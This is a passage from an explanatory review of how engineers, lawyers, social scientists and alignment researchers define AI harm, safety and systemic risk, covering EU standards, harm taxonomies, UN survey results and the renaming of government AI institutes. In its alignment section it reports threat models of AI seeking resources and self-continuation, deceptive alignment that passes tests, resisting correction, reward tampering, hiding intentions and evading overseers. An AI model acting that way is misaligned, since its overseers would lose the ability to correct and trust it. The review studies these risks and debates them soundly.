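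The AI Act follows this approach in classifying systems as high-risk. Carey explains that a system is high-risk because of its function, for example as a safety component of a product, or because of the sector where people use it. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can't avoid this classification merely by calculating a low expected loss.

### The European standard on risk management

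The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) therefore expected standards bodies to have significant influence over how much risk companies may accept in practice. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC is responsible for the standards.

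The dispute before the committee was over whose risk the standard should cover. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) suggested that companies could start from existing frameworks, including ISO 31000, which defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives. This is practical because many companies already have staff who know those frameworks. But an employer could reduce its own risk from a biased hiring model by buying insurance against lawsuits, even though the model would still reject the same applicants.

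The committee's draft, prEN 18228, dated May 2026, addresses risks to the people affected and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It builds on product-safety principles and defines risk as the Act does. ISO 31000 appears only in an informative annex, which contains no requirements. The draft covers property damage only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51 counts it as harm in itself.

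The draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. This is consistent with the argument that a standard should not fix an acceptable level of infringement, but it leaves the first decision about what is acceptable to the company that wants to sell the product. The draft's guidance on setting these criteria for fundamental rights is in an informative annex.

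The draft went for comment to the members of CEN and CENELEC, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. These countries vote on drafts, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on another of the committee's standards. Another 17 partner and liaison organisations can comment but not vote. They include the organisations most likely to speak for a rejected job applicant, such as the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

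Their comments may also come too late for the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure to speed up AI standards, under which a draft that does well in the consultation can skip the final vote. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

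In late 2026 the risk management standard was still a draft. Work began in April 2024, Finland's comment period ended in July 2026, and Germany's consultation on the German and English version ran until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026) by DIN, the German standards body. The committee's quality management standard was further ahead. On 19 October the Commission announced that the Official Journal had published the standard's reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Companies still have some time, because the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as industrial machinery, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*.

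### Whether anyone can score a right

An engineer applying the standard may object that rights can't be scored. Carey, a lawyer, concedes much of this, saying that AI in medical equipment poses tangible, quantifiable threats, while threats to democracy and fundamental rights are more abstract and diffuse. If one assessor rates the severity of a discriminatory rejection at three out of ten and another at eight, no measurement can determine which of them is wrong. Multiplying either score by a probability would produce a number that looks like a finding but still rests on personal judgement.

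One reply is that probability, the other half of the definition, is often measurable. An auditor can count how often a hiring model rejects qualified women and qualified men, or how often a chatbot discloses private information. Lawyers can compare the severity of cases without a numerical scale by asking how many people an infringement affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. The Act also requires only a "combination" of probability and severity, which need not mean multiplication. The research project *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* addresses the same difficulty and proposes a framework for considering the protection of rights together with companies' legitimate purposes and the cost of regulation.

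Engineers also make value judgements, since adding deaths to lost property means deciding how much property loss is equivalent to a death. But once they have decided, they can apply the same value to every accident on the list. Lawyers' comparisons work best within a single right. For example, it is fairly easy to agree that disclosing 10,000 medical records is worse than disclosing ten. The legal approach is much less helpful when a panel has to compare those 10,000 disclosures with 50 discriminatory rejections.

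## Ethicists and social scientists: harm as unequal and cumulative

Many ethicists and social scientists hold that the same error does more or less harm depending on who is exposed to it and what the institutions around them do next. They would ask who the affected people were before comparing 10,000 disclosed medical records with 50 discriminatory rejections. A rejected applicant with two other offers loses very little, while one who lives in a town with a single large employer may lose her livelihood.

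Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If ten employers use ten different programs whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a given suitable applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in ten. Each program's error rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer testing it would find no difference. An accident investigator would have no incident to examine, because nothing crashed and the applicant probably thinks she was unlucky.

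An AI system can also become more dangerous without being changed, if the institution using it gets worse at catching its mistakes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most consequential risk from AI is a decline in society's ability to correct errors. Suppose a hospital's chatbot suggests 100 wrong doses a month and its pharmacists catch 90 of them, so ten reach patients. If the pharmacists get out of practice, or the hospital employs fewer of them, and they catch only half, 50 reach patients. It is debatable whether this is the worst risk from AI, but a definition of harm built around a single dramatic failure would miss it. The paper recommends that safety reviews ask whether a system improves or weakens an institution's ability to catch mistakes.

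### Five kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) sorts these harms into five types, based on a review of 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research. A harm is "sociotechnical" when it arises from the technology and its social setting together.

Representational harms reinforce demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a group. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney reported that adverts shown in online searches for first names associated with Black people were more likely to contain the word "arrest" than those shown for names associated with white people. Allocative harms deprive people of resources or opportunities, as when software that ranks job applicants puts men's CVs first. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works worse for some groups. One study found that speech recognition software made about 35 errors per 100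 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers.

Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, or a person's sense of control over their life. One father learned of his daughter's pregnancy because a shop's analytics had inferred it. The inference was correct, so a more accurate model would not have helped her. Societal harms affect whole institutions, cultures, economies or environments. For example, automated accounts can make a political opinion look much more widely shared than it is.

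One system can cause several of these types of harm at once. If an employer uses the speech software to assess video interviews, a quality-of-service harm becomes an allocative one. About 80% of the works in the review described more than one type.

Shelby and colleagues define harm as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation. This definition does not require the injury or damage that engineers look for, or the breach of a right that lawyers look for. But it fits awkwardly with their counting privacy violations as harms, because a patient who never finds out that a hospital passed on her questions about HIV has had no adverse experience.

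They also admit that the literature they reviewed mostly reflects Eurocentric views, and that any list of harms can draw attention away from those it leaves out. Their categories give a panel shared names for different kinds of harm, but no measure of how serious each is.

### How small losses add up

The speech recognition figures show how a harm can be too small to notice in one person's life and still be large. Suppose a million Black users each dictate one 100-word message a day, and correcting an error takes three seconds. Each user corrects 16 more errors than a white user would, which takes 48 seconds. Nobody would report that as an incident. Over a year, however, the extra work comes to

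1,000,000 people × 16 errors × 3 seconds × 365 days ≈ 4.9 million hours,

or roughly the working time of 2,700 full-time employees. Newer software is probably more accurate, but even one extra error per message would cost about 300,000 hours a year.

Some philosophers would deny that such a total matters morally, because they think no number of trivial losses can outweigh one person's death, and each user here has lost only about five hours in a year. The better argument depends on who loses this time. If the software also mishears the same people in job interviews and on calls to their bank, each loss makes the others worse, and assessing one product at a time will not show this.

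Some cumulative harms are not sums of individual losses. Suppose fake accounts persuade 1,000 of the million voters in an election to switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from the first candidate and gives it to the second, so the gap between them changes by 2,000 votes. If the first candidate would otherwise have won by less than that, the accounts have changed who governs, yet no individual voter has suffered a loss that a doctor or a court could measure. Shelby and colleagues note that societal harms need not arise from any single incident.

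### Whose terms, and which failures

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who also advises the Safety Report, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023) that computer scientists can't define safety alone if it depends on institutions. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large models on which many AI products are built. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda guiding these research priorities was inadequate.

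They claimed that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, including future ones. They were not asking researchers to stop studying advanced AI and turn to present-day bias instead. Their title raises the question of who decides what counts as a safety problem. A Stanford Ethics in Society summary of a workshop that Lazar co-organised identifies community advocacy organisations as a group missing from much of this work, but does not specify what role they should have.

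*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) checks the technical vocabulary against systems that had already failed. It starts from a widely cited 2016 list of safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who defined an accident as a case in which a system built for some task "produced harmful and unexpected results". In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her, but Raji and Dobbe argue that everyone expected cars at that stage of testing to fail. Her death would therefore hardly count as an accident on a strict reading of the definition.

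The car had a human operator to take over when the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could check recordings of how operators behaved but rarely did. Investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Kroll and colleagues suggest remedies for this kind of failure, including senior posts for safety staff, rewards for habitual critics ("curmudgeons"), and honest reviews after near misses.

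Another of Raji and Dobbe's cases had no victim. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a tool built with IBM's Watson to advise on treatment. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so the tool relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a striking new drug on the basis of 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. The tool could not adjust its advice based on so few cases. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient.

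Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should test their ideas of safety against real deployments, and should consult the people a system affects as well as its designers. Their few cases show that the technical vocabulary can miss the main cause of a failure, but not how often it does. Their method is weakest for hazards that have not yet caused a failure, which worry many alignment researchers most.

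More recent studies draw on more cases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children and classifies them by what went wrong, such as misuse, a privacy leak or poor oversight, so that a remedy can address the stage at which the harm became possible. Studies based on real failures can still define harm narrowly. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) uses a database of incidents but counts only behaviour that results in "immediate technical harms", which leaves out most of the slow harms described above.

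### "Harms" and "risks"

Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, propose using "harm" for damage or loss that has already occurred and "risk" for what may occur. They complain that experts mix up the words. For example, a Microsoft list of harms includes "inadequate fail-safes", which cause no damage unless something else goes wrong. They also say that the 2025 Safety Report mislabelled a taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. The taxonomy came from AIAAIC, a project founded by Pownall that records AI incidents.

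Whether a panel writes "harm" or "risk" affects what evidence it expects. To claim that a harm has occurred, someone has to show what happened, to whom and what caused it. Claiming a risk requires showing that something could happen and giving some idea of how likely it is, and the evidence may come from tests, models and comparisons. If a panel writes of "the risk of biased hiring" when software has already turned away qualified women, readers may think the harm hasn't happened yet.

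Pownall and Kanayama believe that companies benefit from this because they can discuss speculative risks without changing their products. Their article gives no direct evidence that companies discuss these risks for that reason, and companies also have an innocent reason to do so, since they can only prevent harms that have not happened yet.

The rule would be hard to apply strictly, because engineers and lawyers define risk in terms of harm and so need the word for events that have not occurred. Shelby and colleagues write of "potential harms" for the same reason. The rule could also work against its supporters' aims, because a biased rejection with a named victim is much easier to document than a gradual loss of skill among pharmacists. A panel could avoid most of these problems by writing "documented harm" and "possible harm", and by using both terms for a biased system that is still in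 use.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI considered exposure to harm throughout its list of risks. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* page, it had 39 members from 33 countries, with expertise ranging from technology to anthropology and human rights. Nelson was a member. The body's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended creating the scientific panel that the UN later set up.

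The Advisory Body's members called compiling a complete and permanent list of AI risks "a fool's errand". They sorted risks by who or what is vulnerable, under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The Safety Report would list a terrorist's use of AI and a self-driving car's error separately because their causes differ, but on the Advisory Body's list both can be threats to an individual's physical safety. The members hoped this would lead governments to ask who is at risk, where, and who should be held accountable. The economic heading includes "underuse of AI" as well as overuse, so it also covers a clinic that can't afford a useful tool.

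The drawback is that the categories overlap. Autonomous weapons, for example, appear under both individual safety and international security. An engineer who wants to know what to fix would also find a list of causes more useful.

For the same report, the Secretary-General's technology office surveyed experts between 13 and 25 May 2024. It invited experts from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, then used referrals to add people from less represented regions. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries. Half were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, their concern that AI harms in each of 14 areas would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

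Overall, 71% of the experts were concerned or very concerned. The figure was 78% for damage to the reliability of information, 75% for states' use of AI in armed conflict, and 74% for inequalities such as the concentration of wealth and power. Fewer than half were this concerned about unintended actions by autonomous AI systems, a category that included loss of control. Military use, one of the experts' main concerns, is outside the later scientific panel's mandate.

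Women gave higher average ratings than men in all 14 areas. The gap was 0.63 points for human rights violations and 0.60 for discrimination, but only 0.25 for unintended autonomous actions. Experience of developing AI made less difference. The average ratings of the 127 respondents with such experience and the 221 without it were all less than 0.2 points from the overall average. A panel that balanced engineers against lawyers but ignored gender might therefore miss a larger source of disagreement, although gender and expertise overlap, because more of the men had technical expertise.

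The survey measures the concerns of people the UN's networks reached, which may differ from those of AI experts in general. Its 18-month horizon ended in November 2025, so someone who thought loss of control unlikely before then, but catastrophic later, could have given it a low rating.

Concern also varied by region. African respondents had the highest overall average, 4.26, compared with 3.93 for the Western group and 3.79 for Asia and the Pacific. African, Latin American and Caribbean respondents were especially worried about military use, discrimination and human rights violations. But only 30 of the 348 respondents were Latin American or Caribbean nationals, so the averages for that group are less certain.

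*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) warns that if the debate leaves out African perspectives, the resulting rules may not address the continent's problems, and it proposes a five-step plan for research and policy. But African governments may have other priorities. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), Iluobe and Selvan read speeches, press releases and national AI strategies from across the continent and found much attention to AI's economic opportunities and comparatively little to safety. They link this to pressing development needs and a wish to catch up. The experts in the UN survey and the officials who write national strategies are different people, so a panel that wants "the African view" will have to decide which group to ask.

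### Whether so wide a notion can set priorities

A panel that counts insulting search results, lost hours, energy use and weakened institutions as harms may not know where to begin. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, objected in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that it is absurd to confuse threats to the survival of civilisation with the question of whether an image generator shows enough women in headscarves. Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, describes the milder worry that a term covering everything from nuclear weapons to workforce skills can lose its meaning.

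*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a reply by defending the broad definition of AI safety as the prevention of any harm from AI systems. It argues that people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary lines between topics. Someone who accepts this definition can still agree with Solana that the end of civilisation would be far worse than a biased picture. A narrow definition also sets priorities, but it does so by excluding some harms before anyone has compared the risks.

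Counting something as a harm does not make it urgent, as the reply says. But judging efforts "on their merits" requires some measure of merit, and neither Shelby and colleagues' five types nor the Advisory Body's four headings provide one. One candidate from moral philosophy is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit or loss matters more the worse off the person is. Suppose one AI fault injures 120 patients in well-staffed hospitals, and another injures 80 patients equally badly in clinics that have no doctor. A panel that simply counts injuries would put the hospital fault first. If it gives double weight to injuries in the clinics, their total is 160 and the clinic fault comes first. The order changes at a weight of 1.5, so the panel's members would have to argue for a figure above or below that.

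## Alignment researchers: AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe

Many alignment researchers use "AI safety" in a narrow sense, to mean preventing catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI systems. They worry most about a failure that nobody could correct afterwards. In both the hospital and the clinic, by contrast, someone can find the fault, correct it and treat the next patient properly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, told Semafor in 2024 that he objects to the broad sense of "AI safety", which covers any harm from AI. He wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. He argued that the two risks are different and that people usually think more clearly about different problems when they keep them apart.

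### The case for the narrow sense

Alignment researchers fear a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, call this kind of danger harm from "misdirected competence". A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine is a different kind of danger, because it is bad at its task.

Alignment researchers argue that it is difficult to write down everything people care about, so a trained system may end up with a goal its developers did not intend. Having more resources and staying switched on help achieve almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to seek both. It would also have reason to behave well while people could still change it, which researchers call "deceptive alignment". Developers could not then use ordinary tests to distinguish a deceptive system from a trustworthy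 one, because both would pass.

Such a failure might also be impossible to reverse. Engineers normally learn from accidents. If a company releases 50 generations of a product, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). When the failure is a bad update to a dosing system, the hospital withdraws it and the next version is safer. But if people permanently lose control of an AI system, they may never get to apply the lesson, so they would have to prevent the first failure without having seen one.

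The last argument for the narrow sense of "safety" is that the broad one can hide how little attention catastrophe gets. A company might employ 100 "safety" researchers, of whom 98 work on spam and offensive images and two on loss of control. Its claim to have 100 safety researchers would be true in the broad sense, but a government could learn almost nothing from it about how well the company is preparing for a catastrophe. Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor article, compared the broad sense to asking the American workplace safety agency to retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions as well. He also feared that political fights over the diversity of AI-generated images would spread to work on biological weapons.

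Not everyone who works on AI safety accepts the takeover argument. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, all of whom took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted the takeover story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more concerned about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human power. The sample was not representative and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which strongly influenced the early field.

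A gradual collapse of institutions would also be a catastrophe, so someone can define AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe without believing in an AI takeover. But including gradual collapse weakens the claim that catastrophe is a separate technical problem, because such a collapse would have much in common with the slow harms that social scientists already study and could happen without a deceptive AI system.

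### From "friendly AI" to an umbrella term

The worry that AI could cause a catastrophe is much older than the term "AI alignment". Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might one day take control. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky wrote about "friendly AI", meaning advanced AI whose goals would be good for people. The term "AI alignment" appeared around 2016 in research on the same problem, according to Jha and colleagues.

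*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, connected "AI safety" to more ordinary machine learning. Its topics included damage a system does as a side effect of its task and dangerous actions it tries while learning. Both problems can occur in a warehouse robot as well as in a superintelligence.

People disagree about which sense of "AI safety" came first. Semafor reported that for most of the previous decade a small group concerned with catastrophe had used the term, while people who studied bias and surveillance saw themselves as working in other fields. Alondra Nelson told Semafor that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the British government tried to narrow it when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Both accounts could be true if Nelson was describing the work people did and Semafor was describing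 what they called it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and references linked to 11 influential papers added another 117. After screening, 383 remained.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program that misclassifies images because some of its training labels were wrong. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward signal, and the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. Most work on goals that conflict with human preferences came under "lack of control enforcement".

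Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the tradition of engineering safety. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who approach safety from other directions, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favours this conclusion, however. A search for "robust" picks up papers on noisy data even if the researchers would never say they worked on AI safety, although the screening removed papers that gave no safety motive. The review also omitted most preprints and online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place, a gap they acknowledge. Their search ended on 1 November 2023. The review is therefore weak evidence about what most people mean by "AI safety", though it is good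 evidence that a large body of broad safety research exists.

### Alignment and safety

Alignment is about whether an AI system does, or aims to do, what some person or standard requires, while safety is about whether it causes harm. A chatbot that helps a poisoner choose a lethal dose is aligned with its user but unsafe. A system with terrible goals and no way to act on them would be misaligned but harmless for now.

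"Alignment" has several meanings of its own. Jha and colleagues identify three, which differ in what people want to align as well as in the standard they apply:

- *Task Reliability* means that a system does what its developers or users want.
- *Social Judiciousness* means that a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends.
- *Takeover Avoidance* means that an advanced system does not pursue outcomes that would be disastrous for people.

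For example, a video site's recommendation software may succeed at its task by getting people to click but fail on Social Judiciousness by making them addicted. Neither result shows whether a much more capable system would try to escape human control.

Progress on one kind of alignment can set back another. People concerned with misinformation will want research that leads chatbots to make fewer false statements, but those concerned with takeover may object that the same research could give a deceptive system a more accurate understanding of its situation, and so make it better at evading its overseers. Similarly, training a model to produce written reasoning that doesn't offend users may teach it to hide its intentions rather than change them.

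Jha and colleagues do not measure how often these conflicts occur, but list this among the questions for future experiments. They also accept that some steps, such as removing dangerous or biased material from training data, help with more than one kind of alignment. Since nobody has yet measured the conflict, a hospital would be wrong to treat it as a reason to tolerate more false statements from its chatbot.

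The AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing these meanings, so an auditor could check a model for demographic bias when the regulator was worried about its ability to copy itself, or the other way round. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers name the system they want to align and the standard they want it to meet. This would also help on expert panels, where an engineer and an alignment researcher could otherwise both vote for "more alignment research" but expect the money to fund different work.

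They also argue that almost nobody wants a takeover, so people who give Takeover Avoidance a low priority usually do so because they find a takeover implausible. If so, much of this dispute is about facts, though those facts are very uncertain.

### The argument for the broad sense

*What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, defends the broad sense in detail. It classifies research by its aim, so work on preventing harm from bias, privacy violations and misinformation counts as AI safety. Its definition excludes research with other aims, such as compensating people whom AI has already harmed or using AI to create new forms of political representation.

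They then argue that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but apply a narrower one in practice when they decide what counts as safety research. For example, the AI Alignment Forum says it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. A 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine learning safety with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Other researchers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes philosophical and policy work. These examples show that influential people use narrower definitions, but not how many others do.

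Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose two purposes for a definition of AI safety: to explain what the field's central projects have in common, and to help reduce harm.

They argue that the narrow sense does badly on the first because much of the field's central work has no special link to catastrophe. Researchers who study how a model reaches its answers, or how attackers can fool it, mostly experiment on existing systems and can apply the results to minor harms as well as major ones. Minor and major harms can also have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data.

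For the second purpose, they compare research communities organised around the different definitions. A community that uses the broad definition would rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. One that uses the narrow definition would automatically give low priority to projects on present, smaller harms, and would leave out experts on those harms when advising governments. If two teams ran the same experiment, it would also count only the team that linked its results to future catastrophe as doing safety research.

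They reply to the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophe by saying that work on catastrophe would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

AI safety projects are especially hard to judge on their merits. A funder might have enough money for only one of two projects, one that would prevent 500 deaths from faulty medical software and another that would make human extinction slightly less likely. With eight billion people alive, lowering the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 would save an expected 80,000 lives, but lowering it by one in 100 million would save only 80. The two projects would save the same expected number of lives if the second lowered the probability by about one in 16 million, and no record of past incidents can show whether the actual reduction would be larger or smaller than that.

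Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that it is much easier to assess technical work on systems that exist. A cautious funder would probably choose the medical project because someone could check whether it had worked. Research on catastrophe could lose an open competition for funding because its benefits, even if very large, are hard to measure. This is the best reason to protect it with a separate name and budget. But researchers in a protected field never have to defend their estimate against other uses of the money, and if the true figure is one in 100 million, protecting the field means saving 420 fewer lives.

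The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky objects mainly to a shared name, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini object mainly to separate institutions and want the same conferences and company teams to cover both kinds of harm. A panel could assess all harms together and still give each one a precise name. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, made a similar suggestion when he told Semafor that people who are worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

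### Safety and security

Lin and colleagues limit safety to unintended harm and define AI security as a system's resilience to deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car that handles every road well is safe in normal use but insecure if a hacker can take over the steering. A medical system that never leaks a record can be secure and still be unsafe because it gives bad advice based on biased training data.

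Safety and security affect each other. A security failure can cause a safety failure, as when a hacker crashes a car. Measures that help with one can also weaken the other. For example, publishing how a model works helps engineers find its faults, but it also helps attackers find its weaknesses.

Under this division, a takeover by a misaligned system is a safety problem because no person intends it. But if the system hides its goals and evades monitoring, engineers have to treat it much as they would a human attacker. US government guidance published in October 2026 takes this approach. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance covers AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls, and draws on established methods for handling cyberattacks.

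Governments also use "AI security" to mean protecting the public from people who use AI as a weapon. This sense is wider than Lin and colleagues' definition because it includes misuse that doesn't require attacking an AI system, such as a terrorist getting help from a chatbot.

### How two institutes lost the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". The risks he listed were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with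 the Home Office.

Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would stop focusing on bias and free speech. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute. But Computer Weekly quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and he told the House of Commons that the new name matched the priorities the team had always had. Computing's report and Kyle's statements could both be true if the institute had done little work on bias before the change, which would fit Nelson's 2024 complaint that its idea of safety was narrow.

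In late 2026 the AI Security Institute still described its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial". In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but warn that its access to models depends on companies' goodwill and has come under threat.

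The American institute started with a much broader remit, which in 2024 included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills. In 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without replacing it with "security". It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

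Its recent work covers both misuse and unintended behaviour. It helped write the guidance on AI agents and worked with the company Scale AI on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

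The centre's position is weak. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November it had no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear this could lead to political interference in the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so outside experts can't easily check whether its findings have changed.

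## What "systemic risk" means, and how the EU Code of Practice settled it

The definition of "systemic risk" has more direct consequences than that of "safety", a word Britain and the United States could drop from their institutes' names while carrying on with much of the same work. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce those models' systemic risks, but this duty doesn't cover risks outside the definition. The experts who drafted the Code of Practice therefore had to decide which risks companies must check for, including whether to list discrimination alongside biological weapons.

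### Four uses of one phrase

In finance, a systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads and brings down a whole system, as when a bank's collapse causes its lenders to fail too. Suppose that over three years employers across the EU replace 200,000 call-centre workers with AI. An economist using the term this way would call the risk systemic if the workers stopped paying their mortgages, local banks failed, and other businesses lost their credit and laid off their own staff. If most of the workers soon found other jobs, the number of layoffs alone would not make the risk systemic.

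The International AI Safety Report's societal sense of "systemic risk" covers the same job losses even if no model fails and no bank collapses, because they come from the widespread use of AI. The 2026 edition words this sense differently in its introduction and its glossary, so a panel that borrows the definition should quote one of them exactly.

The AI Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The job losses may meet that requirement if only those models can handle calls well enough to replace people. If a cheap older model could also do the job, the maker of an advanced model could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models, even if its own product replaced all 200,000 workers.

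The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, lists four categories of systemic risk instead of defining the term: the spread of illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on public debate and elections, and harm to children and to people's well-being. Job losses are not on the list. Only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess these risks, as the digital rights group CDT Europe explains in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A company that sells a model to call centres and runs no platform would not have to assess them.

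Academic researchers tend to use "systemic risk" broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) lists 13 categories based on a literature review, from environmental harm and structural discrimination to loss of control. An economist and a member of the Safety Report's writing team could therefore agree on how many people will lose their call-centre jobs and what will happen to them, but disagree about whether those losses are "systemic".

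### The Act's definition, clause by clause

The final Code reproduces the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. That definition starts with "a risk", so the Act's general definition of risk also applies to systemic risk.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve. To make the standard easier to apply, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can amend that threshold (the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act). The Act does not explain "specific to", and most of the later dispute is about those two words.

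The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since foreseeable effects count, a risk can meet this condition before any harm has happened.

Finally, the effects must be ones "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the company that makes a model, through the firms that build products on it, to the people who use those products. For example, a fault in one model spreads this way if it appears in 500 recruitment products, unlike a fault that one employer introduces when setting up its own product.

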